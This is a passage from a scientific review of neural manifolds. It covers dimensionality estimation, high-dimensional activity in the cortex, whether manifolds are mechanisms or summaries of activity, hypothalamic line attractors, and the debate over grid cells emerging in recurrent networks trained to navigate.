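Fadanni, Pacelli and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring neural manifolds across a wide range of intrinsic dimensions*, tested several estimators on recurrent networks performing tasks that imitate animal experiments. In one task, the network had to respond in the direction of a stimulus as soon as the stimulus appeared. Its activity formed a cone. Distance from the tip corresponded to time within the trial, and the angle around the cone corresponded to the direction of the response, so the expected dimension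 was two.

| Method | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Principal components with more variance than in shuffled data | 7 |
| Distances to the two nearest neighbours | 7.0 |
| Distances to a larger set of neighbours | 3.3 |
| Fadanni and colleagues' local method | 2.4 |

The first estimate is too high because the cone bends through several flat dimensions. The second is too high because, at the smallest distances, noise scatters points in every direction and hides the surface. After the group thinned out the points so that nearest neighbours were farther apart, the same method gave 2.05.

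Their own method works in small neighbourhoods, where a curved surface is nearly flat. For each distance, it measures the fraction of pairs of points that lie within that distance of one another, then finds the dimension whose theoretical curve best fits these fractions. It discards neighbourhoods that fit poorly or look curved, and takes the most common estimate from the rest. It detects strong curvature by checking whether a neighbourhood's centre lies in empty space rather than among the points, as it would on a flat patch.

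The task also affects the estimated dimension. For six tasks with a single stimulus, the local method gave estimates between 2.2 and 2.6. For decisions between two stimuli separated by a delay, the estimates for most networks were between 3.5 and 4, because the networks had to remember the first stimulus until the second arrived. A low dimension may therefore reflect a simple task rather than a limit of the circuit, and this may be true of many of the recordings from motor cortex.

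A recording cannot show more dimensions than it has neurons, however complex the activity. In De and Chaudhuri's simulations, the number of components rises with the number of neurons, then levels off at the value set by the tuning width.

High dimensionality is hard to estimate, even in artificial data with a known number of dimensions. In *Estimating the dimensionality of the manifold underlying multi-electrode neural recordings*, Altan and colleagues built artificial 96-channel recordings from the firing rates of monkey motor cortex. When Fadanni and colleagues reanalysed a curved version of these data with 40 true dimensions, the two neighbour-distance methods estimated 10 or fewer and the local method estimated 17.

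### High-dimensional activity in the cortex

Recordings of thousands of neurons have challenged the idea that cortical activity is generally low-dimensional. For *High-dimensional geometry of population responses in visual cortex* (2019), Carsen Stringer and colleagues imaged about 10,000 neurons in the visual cortex of mice viewing 2,800 natural images. They showed each image twice to separate the response to the image from noise. Suppose a component of the activity has the value s + e₁ on the first showing and s + e₂ on the second, where s is the response to the image and the two noise terms are independent. The noise then cancels on average, so the average product of the two values is the average of s².

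Responses to images were reliable in about a thousand dimensions. The variance of the nth component fell roughly as 1/n, with no point after which the remaining components were negligible. For comparison, the variance of a random walk falls as 1/n², which leaves much less in the higher components.

Such a count could still come from a few variables and narrow tuning, as De and Chaudhuri's calculation shows. Fadanni and colleagues tested this possibility on the data from one of Stringer's mice:

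| Images or patterns shown | Components that hold 95% of the variance | Local estimate of intrinsic dimension |
|---|---|---|
| 2,800 natural images, first recording | about 1,200 | 215 |
| 2,800 natural images, second recording | about 1,200 | 189 |
| 32 natural images | about 28 | about 20 |
| Moving stripes in 32 directions | about 27 | about 12 |

They found no sign of curvature and concluded that the responses form a high-dimensional, nearly flat manifold, which supports Stringer's result. But their test for curvature may be too weak here. It divides the distance from the centre to the closest point by the average distance between nearest neighbours, and treats values above 2 as a sign of curvature. In the recordings with 2,800 images, 95% of the values were below 0.65. If the responses to different images were all perpendicular to one another, the ratio would be about 0.71 whether the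 manifold was curved or flat. A few thousand images may be too few to reveal the curvature between them.

The result for moving stripes is also puzzling. The patterns differed only in direction, so without noise the responses should lie close to a closed curve, which has an intrinsic dimension of one. The estimate was 12, probably because of noise or the wide spacing between the 32 directions. Recordings with more finely spaced angles have shown a loop in the same area.

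In *Simultaneous, cortex-wide dynamics of up to 1 million neurons*, Jason Manley and colleagues (2024) found that the number of dimensions they could measure reliably grew as they included more neurons from across the mouse cortex, with no sign of levelling off. Half of the variance lay in 16 dimensions related to the animal's behaviour. The remaining dimensions had no obvious connection to behaviour or sensory input.

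If the neurons were tuned to a handful of variables, the number of components should eventually level off. Seeing this could take a very large recording, because Gaussian tuning to eight variables requires more than 600,000 components. Growth up to a million neurons is therefore strong evidence against a low embedding dimension, but weaker evidence against a low intrinsic dimension.

Low-dimensional structure and widespread information can also coexist. For *Sleep reveals dynamics integrating and segregating movement and stimulus representations in V1*, Fermino de Oliveira, Kim and colleagues (2026) recorded about 160 units per session in mouse visual cortex. They found the principal components in one part of the non-REM sleep data, measured their variance in another, and compared it with a baseline made by shuffling the identities of the neurons 10,000 times. A small set of dimensions had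 more variance than the baseline, another set had less, and the rest were near it.

In awake mice, the few dominant dimensions carried the most information per dimension about facial movements, but the dimensions near the baseline carried more in total because there were so many of them. Information about images was concentrated in the dominant dimensions and in those that were unusually quiet during sleep. Keeping only the components with the most variance would therefore have discarded part of the visual signal.

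### Checks for an analysis

These errors suggest six checks for a reported manifold.

1. **Compare it with null data that are equally smooth.** The independently wandering neurons pass a test against shuffled time windows and fail one against randomly shifted recordings.
2. **Change the length of the recording.** The first wave from a random walk always completes half a cycle, so in a recording half as long, its period is also halved. A real oscillation keeps its period.
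3. **Test the components on new data.** If 100 neurons wander independently, the plane that contains the circle from one trial should hold only about 2% of the variance in the next. This check does not catch the artefact from timing offsets if the offsets repeat in every trial.
4. **Estimate the dimension with linear and local methods, at several scales.** For the network with the cone, counting components gave 7 and the local method gave 2.4. Thinning the points then showed that noise had inflated another estimate.
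5. **Repeat the analysis with different numbers and groups of neurons.** The count of components for a ring levels off as neurons are added, while Manley's did not. The mixture of 483 grid cells gave no clear shape until Hermansen and colleagues separated the cells.
6. **Check the shape against a measurement that played no part in finding it.** *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) plots the training of small transformers with principal component analysis and warns that turning points in such plots can be Lissajous artefacts. It treats the turns as meaningful only because the models' errors on unfamiliar inputs follow the same trend. For a CEBRA embedding trained on heading, the measured heading cannot serve as this independent check on the same data.

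## Whether manifolds are mechanisms or summaries of brain activity

A manifold that passes those checks is a real regularity in the recording, but neuroscientists disagree about what it explains. Some think manifolds are part of how the brain works. Others think they summarize activity that only the wiring can explain, and still others think they contain little that the neurons' tuning curves don't.

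### The states a circuit can reach

Perich and Narain (2025), in *A neural manifold view of the brain*, describe a manifold as "the possible collective states of a population of neurons" under the constraints on the circuit. Some constraints are intrinsic, such as the connections between the neurons, and others are extrinsic, such as the animal's behaviour. A manifold in this sense is like a shoulder's range of motion, which is a property of the body and includes positions that nobody has seen the arm take. A manifold computed from a recording is only an estimate, because the animal visits only some of the possible states.

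The best evidence for this view comes from brain-computer interface experiments, in which the manifold predicted what monkeys would fail to learn within a day. The Transmitter's *Neural manifolds*, an essay that defends the approach, counts this result as causal evidence. Juan Gallego, who studied the shared subspaces in motor cortex, also considers manifolds "real and useful" (Middlebrooks, 2026).

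The Transmitter essay also argues that high-dimensional recordings are compatible with manifolds. Its definition requires only that activity stay on a smooth, continuous surface whose intrinsic dimension is smaller than the number of neurons. The embedding dimension can be as large as the population. This definition is easy to satisfy. The responses of 10,000 visual neurons, with an estimated intrinsic dimension of about 200, would qualify even though nobody can say what the 200 coordinates represent.

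A manifold can also be real in this sense without the circuit producing it. The relay cells from the first section have a ring of possible states, but only while the outside compass signal sets their firing rates.

### What the tuning curves leave out

A sceptic can point to Kriegeskorte and Wei's result that tuning curves determine a manifold's shape, but the shape does not determine the tuning curves. Anyone who has measured all the tuning curves can therefore compute the manifold, and has information that its shape leaves out. On this argument, the ring from eight neurons is just another way of plotting their eight cosine tuning curves.

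*A unifying perspective on neural manifolds and circuits for cognition* (Langdon, Genkin and Engel, 2023) accepts this for responses averaged over many trials. But a tuning curve requires a variable the researcher can measure, and sometimes there is none. Zebrafish larvae held still under a microscope had no changing head direction to plot firing rates against, yet the activity of their hindbrain neurons formed a ring. Manifold analysis can also reveal variables the researcher did not measure. In rodents making decisions, hippocampal activity lay on a manifold that represented both the animal's location and the evidence it had accumulated.

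Averaging also discards the timing of neurons relative to one another, on which the grid-cell torus depended in di Sarra and colleagues' analysis.

### Tying a manifold to connections

Langdon and colleagues still regard a manifold without a circuit as an abstract statistical description. Different methods can give contradictory accounts of the same recording, with no clear way to decide between them. A circuit predicts what will happen when an experimenter changes a neuron or connection, so experiments can prove it wrong. *Latent computing by biological neural networks* (2025) similarly holds that dimensionality reduction does not give a causal model of the dynamics, though it can be a first step towards one.

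Langdon and colleagues also reject the more radical view that population activity makes understanding the wiring unnecessary or impossible. They argue that the manifold and the circuit are inseparable, and show how the two correspond in linear networks. For example, a large network can contain a two-node circuit in which node A excites node B, even if no neuron in the network corresponds to either node.

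For example, suppose four neurons represent A with the pattern (1, 1, 1, 1) and B with the pattern (1, −1, 1, −1), where the numbers are firing rates relative to each neuron's average. Suppose also that all four neurons excite neurons 1 and 3 and inhibit neurons 2 and 4, each with a strength of 1/4. When pattern A is active, neurons 1 and 3 receive an input of 1 and neurons 2 and 4 receive −1. This input matches pattern B, so A drives B. When pattern B is active, its positive and negative entries cancel, so no neuron receives any input and B does not drive A.

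An anatomist who examined one connection at a time would miss this arrangement. Langdon and colleagues caution that nobody knows whether brains use it, because many other mechanisms could also produce low-dimensional activity.

### Different circuits with the same activity

Even if a manifold needs a circuit to explain it, researchers generally can't work out that circuit from the activity alone. Suppose neurons 1 and 2 always fire at the same rate, and both connect to neuron 3. Weights of 1 and 1 give neuron 3 the same input as weights of 2 and 0, or of 5 and −3. No recording of this activity can distinguish the three circuits, although neuron 2 excites neuron 3 in the first circuit and inhibits it in the last.

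*Identifying Connectivity Distributions from Neural Dynamics Using Flows* (Kim, Pereira-Obilinovic and colleagues, 2026) derives a general version for very large networks whose connections combine a few patterns. The dynamics depend only on the average output weight of neurons that respond alike, so many spreads around that average produce the same dynamics. The paper's method picks the distribution of weights that requires the fewest assumptions beyond what the activity requires, but the researcher still has to choose the spread. Experiments that disturb the neurons could narrow the choice, as could the biological rule that a neuron either excites all its targets or inhibits all of them. If neuron 2 is excitatory, the weights 5 and −3 are impossible, but the other two pairs remain possible.

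Even the overall layout of the connections can differ. Pezon, Schmutz and Gerstner (2026), in *Linking neural manifolds to circuit structure in recurrent networks*, found that circuits with different topologies can produce equivalent low-dimensional dynamics. A simplified ring attractor illustrates how. Give each neuron i a position mᵢ in a plane, and let the connection between neurons i and j have the strength (c/N) mᵢ·mⱼ. This is positive if the two positions lie in similar directions from the centre and negative if they lie in opposite directions. Let a neuron's output be 1 when its total input is positive and −1 when it is negative. A single point z in the plane then describes the state of the whole network, and it moves according to

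τ dz/dt = −z + c ⟨mᵢ sign(mᵢ·z)⟩,

where the angle brackets mean the average over all neurons.

If the neurons' positions are spread evenly around a circle of radius 1, this average is an arrow of length 2/π in the direction of z. If the positions scatter randomly around the centre, with a Gaussian spread of 1 along each axis, the arrow has length √(2/π). Setting c to π/2 in the first network and √(π/2) in the second gives both the same equation:

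τ dz/dt = −z + z/|z|.

In both networks, the point settles at a distance of 1 from the centre and can rest at any angle, so both are ring attractors. But the neurons' positions form a ring in the first network and fill a disc in the second.

With these on-off outputs, the neurons' firing would look the same for the disc and the circle. With graded outputs, neurons far from the centre of the disc would respond more strongly than those near it, while those on the circle would all respond equally. Pezon and colleagues likewise find that a circuit's structure constrains its dynamics and the mix of single-neuron properties. Researchers can use these constraints to rule out models that don't match a recording.

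Both networks have the same rotational symmetry, although the second has it only on average. An earlier conference abstract, Pezon's *Linking Neural Manifolds to Circuit Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2024), identifies the symmetries of the connections as the link between a circuit and its manifold. This is one way to resolve the conflict Clark and colleagues describe between the symmetry of attractor models and the disorder of mammalian neurons. *Finding clues to circuit structure in population dynamics and single-neuron selectivity* (2026), a commentary on the published study, notes that the study's models range from ordered neurons to fully random ones.

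The rodent head-direction system may be a real example of this ambiguity. Langdon and colleagues point out that head-direction cells seem to lack strong connections with one another. Models can produce the same ring through inhibition between these cells and rotation cells instead.

### A line attractor in the hypothalamus

The same ambiguity arose in research on aggression in mice. Neurons in part of the ventromedial hypothalamus, a region deep in the brain, trigger attacks when researchers activate them with light, but very few of them fire specifically during attacks. Nair, Karigo and colleagues (2023) therefore looked for a signal in the combined activity of the population (*An approximate line attractor in the hypothalamus encodes an aggressive state*).

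They fitted a model to calcium imaging data from six mice that had encountered other mice, reducing the activity to seven or eight dimensions. The model switches between three or four states, each with its own linear rule like the dx/dt = Mx used for motor cortex. They used each rule to calculate a time constant for every dimension, which is the time an input takes to fade to 37% of its initial size.

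In the state where attacks were most likely, one dimension had a time constant of over 100 seconds, far longer than the others. Activity along this dimension rose as encounters escalated, averaging 0.30 on a normalised scale while the mice sniffed an intruder, 0.66 during dominance mounting and 0.82 during attacks. It decayed over tens of seconds after the intruder had gone. The group concluded that the population has an approximate line attractor, like a trough with a nearly level floor, and that the position along it may represent how aggressive the mouse is. Mice with longer time constants were more aggressive.

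The trough is a feature of the fitted model, and other circuits could produce the same recording. The hypothalamus might receive a slowly rising signal from elsewhere, or each neuron might sustain its own activity. A circuit wired as a feedforward chain could also hold a signal for a long time without any attractor.

Qian, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2024), in *Partial observation can induce mechanistic mismatches in data-constrained models of neural dynamics*, tested whether fitted models can tell a chain from a line attractor. Both are networks of the form

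τ dr/dt = −r + Jr + input.

In a line attractor, the connections J return a fraction λ of one activity pattern to itself, so the pattern decays with the time constant τ/(1 − λ). With τ = 0.1 seconds and λ = 0.99, it lasts about 10 seconds. In a feedforward chain, each stage passes its activity to the next instead of exciting itself, and a final stage adds up the activity of all the others. The total stays nearly constant until the signal reaches the end of the chain, which takes about 10 seconds for 100 stages.

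The researchers simulated both networks, recorded 5% of the neurons in each, and fitted a linear model with five hidden dimensions to each recording. Both models reproduced the recorded activity very well and appeared to be line attractors. Both scored above 6 on Nair and colleagues' line attractor score, which is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the longest time constant to the second longest, so the longest was more than 64 times the second longest.

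The fit was wrong for the chain because a small model can't contain a long chain. Five stages of 0.1 seconds hold a signal for only about half a second, so the model can match a slow recording only through strong self-excitation. When the researchers recorded few neurons, real line attractors still looked like line attractors, but so did other circuits. Nair and colleagues had chosen the smallest model that captured 90% of the variance, which favours self-excitation for the same reason.

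Some knowledge of the wiring can prevent such errors. *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (2026) fitted models to a simulated zebrafish circuit with known connections. An unconstrained model largely missed the input that one population received from another and relied on false connections within the receiving population. When the researchers pushed this model into an extreme state, it oscillated in ways the original circuit did not. They told a second model which connections existed between the two populations, but not how strong they were. This model recovered the signs and relative sizes of the connections and followed the original circuit's return to rest.

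### Pushing activity along the line and off it

Vinograd, Nair and colleagues (2024), in *Causal evidence of a line attractor encoding an affective state*, tested the line attractor by stimulating individual neurons. Their method required fixing a mouse's head under a microscope, which prevents it from fighting, but many of the neurons that respond during fighting also respond when a mouse watches other mice fight. In freely moving mice that both fought and watched fights, about 70% of the neurons that contributed to the line attractor during fighting also did so during watching.

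The group fitted the model while a mouse watched a fight, then removed the fighting mice and used lasers to activate five neurons at a time, in pulses 20 seconds apart. Some sets of neurons contributed most to the slow dimension and others to a faster one. If the slow dimension has a time constant of 100 seconds, 82% of each pulse's effect remains when the next one arrives. The total effect 20 seconds after each of three equal pulses should then be 0.82, 1.49 and 2.04 times the initial effect of a single pulse. In a dimension with a time constant of 5 seconds, only 2% of a pulse's effect would remain after 20 seconds.

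In eight mice, repeated pulses to slow-dimension neurons moved the activity further along the line, until it levelled off after the third pulse. In seven mice, pulses to fast-dimension neurons pushed the activity off the line, and it returned close to where it had started. When the experimenters first moved the activity along the line and then pushed it off, it returned to the new position instead of the original one. Activating randomly chosen neurons that contributed to neither dimension had no such effects.

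A slow signal from outside can't easily explain these results, because the other mice had gone and the activity rose in step with the laser. Slow-dimension neurons that the laser had not targeted showed the same build-up, even when cells within 50 micrometres of a target were left out, so the neurons were not simply sustaining their own activity. Mice with a more stable line also had stronger functional connections among the slow-dimension neurons.

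A feedforward chain remains possible, since one that held a signal for much longer than 20 seconds would also add up the pulses. Qian and colleagues did not settle how precisely an experimenter must target neurons to distinguish the two circuits. The feedback could also run through other brain regions. The activity moved partway back after every pulse, so the hypothalamus holds a position only approximately.

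*Encoding of female mating dynamics by a hypothalamic line attractor* reports a similar test in freely behaving female mice. Researchers briefly inhibited the same region with light, pushing its activity off a line they had found there. When the light went off, the activity returned to the nearest stable point on the line, wherever on the line it had been before the inhibition. A model fitted only to undisturbed activity predicted the path back, which is stronger support than a good fit to the original recording.

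### Information that the brain uses

Moving the activity along the line did not obviously change the behaviour of Vinograd's mice. This is weak evidence against a role in aggression, because a mouse with its head fixed can't attack. Earlier experiments suggest that the rest of the brain responds to the strength of this activity. When researchers activated these neurons with increasingly strong light, mice first sniffed, then mounted, then attacked.

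A researcher who records all eight neurons in the ring can work out the heading. But a downstream neuron that receives input only from the cells that prefer 0° and 180° can't use the ring to distinguish 60° from 300°, because each of those cells fires at the same rate for both headings.

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, apply this distinction to brains and artificial networks. Researchers can decode the category of a seen object from many parts of the human visual system, but only some of these representations predict how people categorise it. Language models can encode linguistic properties that they don't need for the task they were trained on. Interpretability researchers often train a small classifier, called a probe, to read a property from a model's activations, but the probe's accuracy does not reliably show how much the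 property matters to the model's behaviour. Hu and colleagues therefore recommend removing or changing the information and checking whether later computations change as expected.

Langdon and colleagues describe a case in which this kind of test decided between two analyses of recurrent networks. The networks were trained on a task in which the context determines which stimulus matters. One analysis looked for directions in the networks' activity that correlated with each task variable, and the other fitted a small circuit to that activity. The two analyses gave contradictory accounts of how the networks represented the irrelevant stimulus. When researchers perturbed the networks, the results supported only the fitted circuit's account.

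An effect on behaviour does not by itself show what a component does. Hu and colleagues cite experiments in which suddenly silencing a song region in zebra finches immediately disrupted singing, whereas permanently destroying it caused only a temporary deficit. The sudden silencing had disturbed downstream circuits. In language models, removing attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, can understate their role because later components can partly compensate. Hu and colleagues advise researchers to state which operation a component performs, then predict which quantities an intervention should change and which it should leave unchanged.

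Researchers know exactly which information controls the cursor in a brain-computer interface because they wrote the decoder, but they don't know as precisely how the rest of the brain uses the fly's ring or the rat's torus.

### The brain cases against the five tests

| Case | Shape | Persistence | Return | Wiring | Movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fly compass | Ring | Yes, in darkness | Yes, after a laser push | Yes, in the connectome | Yes, with a laser |
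| Mouse head direction | Ring | Yes in REM sleep, but a cone in non-REM sleep | Suggested by undisturbed activity | Unknown | Only through the senses |
| Grid cells | Torus | Yes, in most modules | Untested | Unknown | Only through the senses and running |
| Motor cortex, reaching | No predicted shape | Across similar tasks | Yes, to a flat subspace | Unknown | Untested |
| Motor cortex, interface | No predicted shape | Within a day | Untested | Only in models | Yes, by the monkey itself |
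| Mouse hypothalamus | Line, in a fitted model | From fighting to watching | Yes, after laser and light pushes | Partly, from stimulation | Yes, but with some decay |

Qian and colleagues describe an experiment on reaching in which light briefly disturbed monkey motor cortex and the activity quickly returned to a low-dimensional subspace. This does not prove that the disturbed neurons restored the activity themselves. Hu and colleagues describe an experiment on a frontal area that mice use to plan movements. When researchers silenced this area in one hemisphere, its activity soon returned to its normal course because the intact hemisphere restored it, but when they silenced it in both, the activity did not recover before the mouse had to respond.

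For the brain-computer interface, the evidence linking manifolds to wiring comes from simulations such as *Perturbing low dimensional activity manifolds in spiking neuronal networks*. The movement entry is also less informative here than elsewhere, because the decoder guarantees that the activity moves the cursor.

Langdon and colleagues suggest tests for grid cells that don't require targeting individual cells. Cooling the cortex would slow the neurons, and a drug could change the strength of inhibition between them. Competing circuit models predict different effects on how pairs of grid cells fire relative to each other, and researchers could measure these effects with only a few neurons.

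On present evidence, the fly's ring is a mechanism that the circuit maintains. The hypothalamic line is probably one too, though its exact circuit is unknown. The grid-cell torus and the mouse's ring persist in REM sleep, which strongly suggests that the brain maintains them, but researchers have not yet confirmed this by directly manipulating the cells. The motor cortex subspace is still mainly a summary, although it predicts which new mappings a monkey can learn in a day.

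## Recurrent networks trained to navigate

The wiring of the mammalian compass and grid-cell systems is still mostly unknown. In an artificial network, a researcher can read every connection and record every unit, the equivalent of a neuron. The closest artificial match to these circuits is a recurrent network (one whose units send signals back to one another) trained to track a heading or position from movement signals alone. Training starts from random connections and adjusts them step by step to reduce the network's error. If a ring or a torus develops, nobody wired it in by hand, but it is hard to tell whether the shape came from the navigation task or from the researchers' other choices.

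### Grid-like units in 2018

Cueva and Wei (2018), in *Emergence of grid-like representations by training recurrent neural networks*, simulated an animal wandering around an arena. At every step, a network of 100 units received the animal's speed and direction and had to output the animal's x and y coordinates. Training also penalised strong activity and large input and output weights. Each run lasted 50 times longer than a single unit can hold its activity, so the network could track the animal's position only through its connections.

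After training, some units were active at regularly spaced places that formed a lattice. Others responded in parallel bands, along one wall, or in irregular patches. The lattices were rectangular in a square arena and closer to triangular in triangular and hexagonal ones, whereas a rat's grid cells fire in a triangular lattice even in a square box. The network's lattices also repeated only a few times.

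The wall units appeared early in training and the grid-like units later. Cueva and Wei compare this order with development in rats, whose border cells appear before regular grid cells. The similarity may be superficial, because the network learned its grid by being trained to navigate, whereas the entorhinal activity of ten-day-old rat pups forms tori before they can explore.

In the same year, Andrea Banino and colleagues at DeepMind trained a more complex network to output the activity of simulated place cells, each with a single Gaussian firing field. Grid-like units appeared in a non-recurrent layer after the recurrent part of the network. The team claimed that such representations "emerge in a generic network trained to path integrate".

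Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2023), in *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells*, later tested this claim using the grid score, which is high when a unit's firing map looks the same after a 60° rotation. The units in Banino's network scored no higher than smoothed random noise. The network also stopped tracking position outside its training arena. When a wall was removed and the simulated animal walked past the boundary, most units kept the values they had there.

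### A ring with the predicted wiring

In *Emergence of functional and structural properties of the head direction system*, Cueva, Wang and colleagues (2019) trained a 100-unit network on an easier task, tracking heading. The network received an initial heading and then only the turning speed at each step, and had to output the sine and cosine of the current heading.

Of the 88 units that were active after training, some, called compass units, responded to heading and hardly at all to turning speed. The others, called shifters, responded to both, with one group for clockwise turns and another for anticlockwise turns. Compass units with similar preferred headings excited each other, and those with opposite preferences inhibited each other. Each shifter excited compass units slightly ahead of its own heading in the direction of the turn. The rotation cells in Skaggs and colleagues' 1995 model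 have the same offset, as do the fly's PEN neurons.

The researchers then cut sets of connections while the simulated animal was still:

| Connections cut | Effect on the bump of activity |
|---|---|
| From the compass units | It dissolved, then formed again without input once the connections were restored |
| From the clockwise shifters | It drifted anticlockwise |
| From the anticlockwise shifters | It drifted clockwise |
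| From both groups of shifters | It stayed in place |

The two groups of shifters therefore push in opposite directions and cancel out when the animal is still. These experiments and the wiring together cover more of the five tests than any recording from a mammal does.

The stored headings formed a ring in two principal components that accounted for 91% of the variance. The training signal partly guaranteed this. The network was trained to output the sine and cosine of the heading, which trace a circle as the heading turns. Because the output is a weighted sum of the units' activity, that activity must contain a loop. But the training signal did not specify the wiring. Networks trained on slow turns developed more compass units, and those trained on fast turns developed more shifters.

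### Why some targets produce hexagons

Sorscher and colleagues explained when lattices appear and what shape they take. Their theory considers one unit at a time. Let g be the unit's firing map, a list of its activity at every place in the arena, and let P be a table of the target place cells' activity at the same places. The best map minimises

‖P − g gᵀP‖² + σ(g), with gᵀg = 1.

The first term is the error that remains when the unit's map reconstructs the place cells as well as it can. The second penalizes negative activity. Without the penalty, the solution is the first principal component of the target activity. If the place cells cover the arena evenly and have identical fields, the components are waves, for the same reason that evenly spaced tuning curves produced waves in earlier sections. The first component is the wave with the most power in the target fields.

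For a Gaussian field, the power is greatest for the longest waves, so the winners are the longest that fit in the arena. In a square arena these run parallel to the walls, and their sum is a square lattice. The result changes if each place cell has a suppressive surround, so that its output falls below the baseline in a band around its field. Such a field is the difference between a narrow Gaussian and a wide one. If the two have widths σ₁ and σ₂ and equal volumes, the strongest waves have the spatial frequency k given by

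k² = 2 ln(σ₂²/σ₁²) / (σ₂² − σ₁²).

Widths of 12 and 24 cm give waves 78 cm long. Waves of this length have equal power in every direction, so any mixture of them reconstructs the targets equally well.

The penalty for negative activity breaks the tie. A sum of waves dips below its average, and the deeper the dip, the more a unit that cannot have negative activity must raise its whole map.

| Pattern | Waves of equal strength | Lowest point, in standard deviations below the average |
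|---|---|---|
| Stripes | One | 1.41 |
| Square lattice | Two, at right angles | 2.00 |
| Hexagonal lattice | Three, 120° apart | 1.22 |

The hexagonal lattice goes below zero the least. Sorscher and colleagues prove that the penalty on negative firing rates favours three waves whose direction vectors add up to zero. Since the vectors have equal lengths, they must point 120° apart, as in the plane-wave formula for grid cells.

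As predicted, simulated networks formed square lattices with wide fields and no surround, irregular patterns with a surround, and hexagons with a surround and non-negative activity.

The researchers also searched a trained recurrent network of 4,096 units for activity patterns that stayed nearly constant when the simulated animal was still. The barcode of these patterns was that of a torus. When they arranged the units by the phase of their lattices, the average connections had the simple centre-surround layout of hand-built attractor models, although the connections of any single unit looked disordered. The torus was less exact than in those models. The state returned only approximately to its starting point after one lattice spacing, because irregular units were active alongside the grid units.

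### Eleven thousand networks

In the theory, the hexagons come from the target fields and the constraint that activity cannot be negative, and the formula above has no term for movement. Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete objected on these grounds in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* (2022), arguing that researchers had built grid cells into the training target and then presented them as a product of path integration.

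Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022) tested the claim that networks trained to path integrate develop grid cells. They trained more than 11,000 networks, varying the type of network, the training method and the output target. Two of their choices favoured the claim: they concentrated on settings that had produced grid cells in earlier papers, and they counted a network as possibly having grid cells if even one unit passed a threshold score. Most networks tracked position to within 10 cm, but few had any grid-like units.

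Whether grid cells appeared depended on the output target. Networks trained to output coordinates or Gaussian place cells did not develop them, and lattices appeared only for a narrow set of targets with a surround. Earlier papers had described their target as a difference of two Gaussians of equal height, but their code used a difference of softmaxes, which are Gaussians rescaled so that each sums to one over all the place cells. The target as described produced no grids. When the researchers varied the heights of the two Gaussians within the range where the theory allows lattices, one of 1,086 runs did better than the softmax target, and two runs that differed from it only in their random starting point did poorly.

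Each network developed only one grid module, whereas a rat has several. The width of the target fields set the grid's spacing, as the formula predicts, since doubling both widths doubles the wavelength. A network's grid spacing is therefore not an independent prediction about the brain. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave the target cells several fields of different sizes, as real place cells have, the grids disappeared, although the networks still tracked position well.

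### The replies

Sorscher and colleagues published a response that treated the objection as one about fine-tuning, and released new code in which Gaussian targets produced square lattices. Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023) replied in *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators* that they objected to targets with no functional or biological justification, not to tuning. The target with a surround did not improve path integration, and place cells do not seem to have such surrounds.

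They also tested variations of the new code, which trained a more complex network, like Banino's, using dropout that randomly switched off half the units in the grid layer. When they reduced or removed the dropout, or changed the learning rate, the lattices vanished but the network still tracked position.

The two sides also disagreed about how sensitive the grids are to the width of the target fields. In the response, the grids were robust across the tested widths of 11 to 13 cm. Schaeffer and colleagues tested widths of 8 to 20 cm and found the grids highly sensitive, even in networks of the same size. They also found that non-negative activity increased the number of both square and hexagonal lattices, contrary to the theory.

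In *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?*, Dorrell and Whittington (2026) review the dispute. They regard the unrealistic place cells as a more serious problem than the fine-tuning, which they do not consider fatal because the brain could use the right settings.

Sorscher and colleagues had also argued that trained networks fit neural recordings better than hand-built models do. In 2021, Aran Nayebi and colleagues reported that such networks predicted activity in the mouse entorhinal cortex almost as well as recordings from other mice did. Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that this measures how many dimensions a network's activity has. Their measure of dimension, the participation ratio, is

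(Σλ)² / Σλ²,

where each λ is the variance along one principal component. It equals 4 if four components have equal variance, and 1 if one component has all of it. Networks with higher ratios predicted the mouse data better, perhaps because a regression with more independent patterns to combine can fit almost anything more closely. Other groups found the same relation for vision in macaques and hearing in humans. A good fit to recordings is therefore weak evidence that a network and a brain use the same manifold.

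### What path integration adds

Dorrell and Whittington propose that path integration explains the relation between cells, since the target fields alone may be enough to produce hexagons. Networks trained only to encode position can develop hexagonal units, but with lattices rotated relative to one another, typically in two groups 30° apart. Networks that must also path integrate develop units with the same lattice, shifted by different amounts, as in a rat's module, and only such a population forms a torus.

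Shifted copies make movement easy to track. Suppose a unit has several firing fields scattered at random. If that unit is active and the animal steps north, the next unit to become active depends on which field the animal was in, so the network would need a separate rule for each place. If all units share one lattice, the same unit comes next whichever field the animal started from. Formally, the review requires that

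g(x + Δx) = W(Δx) g(x) for every position x,

where g(x) is now the activity of all the units at position x and W(Δx) is a set of connections that depends on the step but not on the position.

Shared lattices are wasteful if the only goal is to encode position, because all the cells in a module fail to distinguish the same pairs of places. Which code is best depends on the training objective as well as on path integration. A linear objective keeps rewarding the network for pushing apart places that it already distinguishes well. A nonlinear one stops once they are far enough apart, so the network works on the places it still confuses. For a small number of units with non-negative activity, Dorrell and Whittington give these optimal codes:

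| Objective | Without path integration | With path integration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Place cells with one field | One grid module |
| Nonlinear | Place cells with several irregular fields | Several grid modules |

Several modules can represent many more places than plain place cells can with the same number of cells. On a track, 20 place cells can mark 20 positions. If 9 cells each fire at every 9th position and the other 11 each fire at every 11th, the two modules together distinguish 99 positions. To read such a code, a downstream neuron has to detect a combination of active cells, which a linear decoder cannot do. When there are enough neurons to give every position its own cell, plain place cells are optimal in all four cases.

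The networks in the 2022 study had only one module each for the same reason, since their objectives behaved like the linear ones. Schaeffer and colleagues later obtained several aligned modules by training a network to keep its activity for distant places distinct, limit its activity, and change its activity by equal amounts for equal small movements. The third requirement also appears in *Emergence of Grid-like Representations by Training Recurrent Networks with Conformal Normalization* (2023), which rescales the velocity input to satisfy it and reports that it is crucial for hexagonal patterns in several types of recurrent network.

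### Which conditions force a torus

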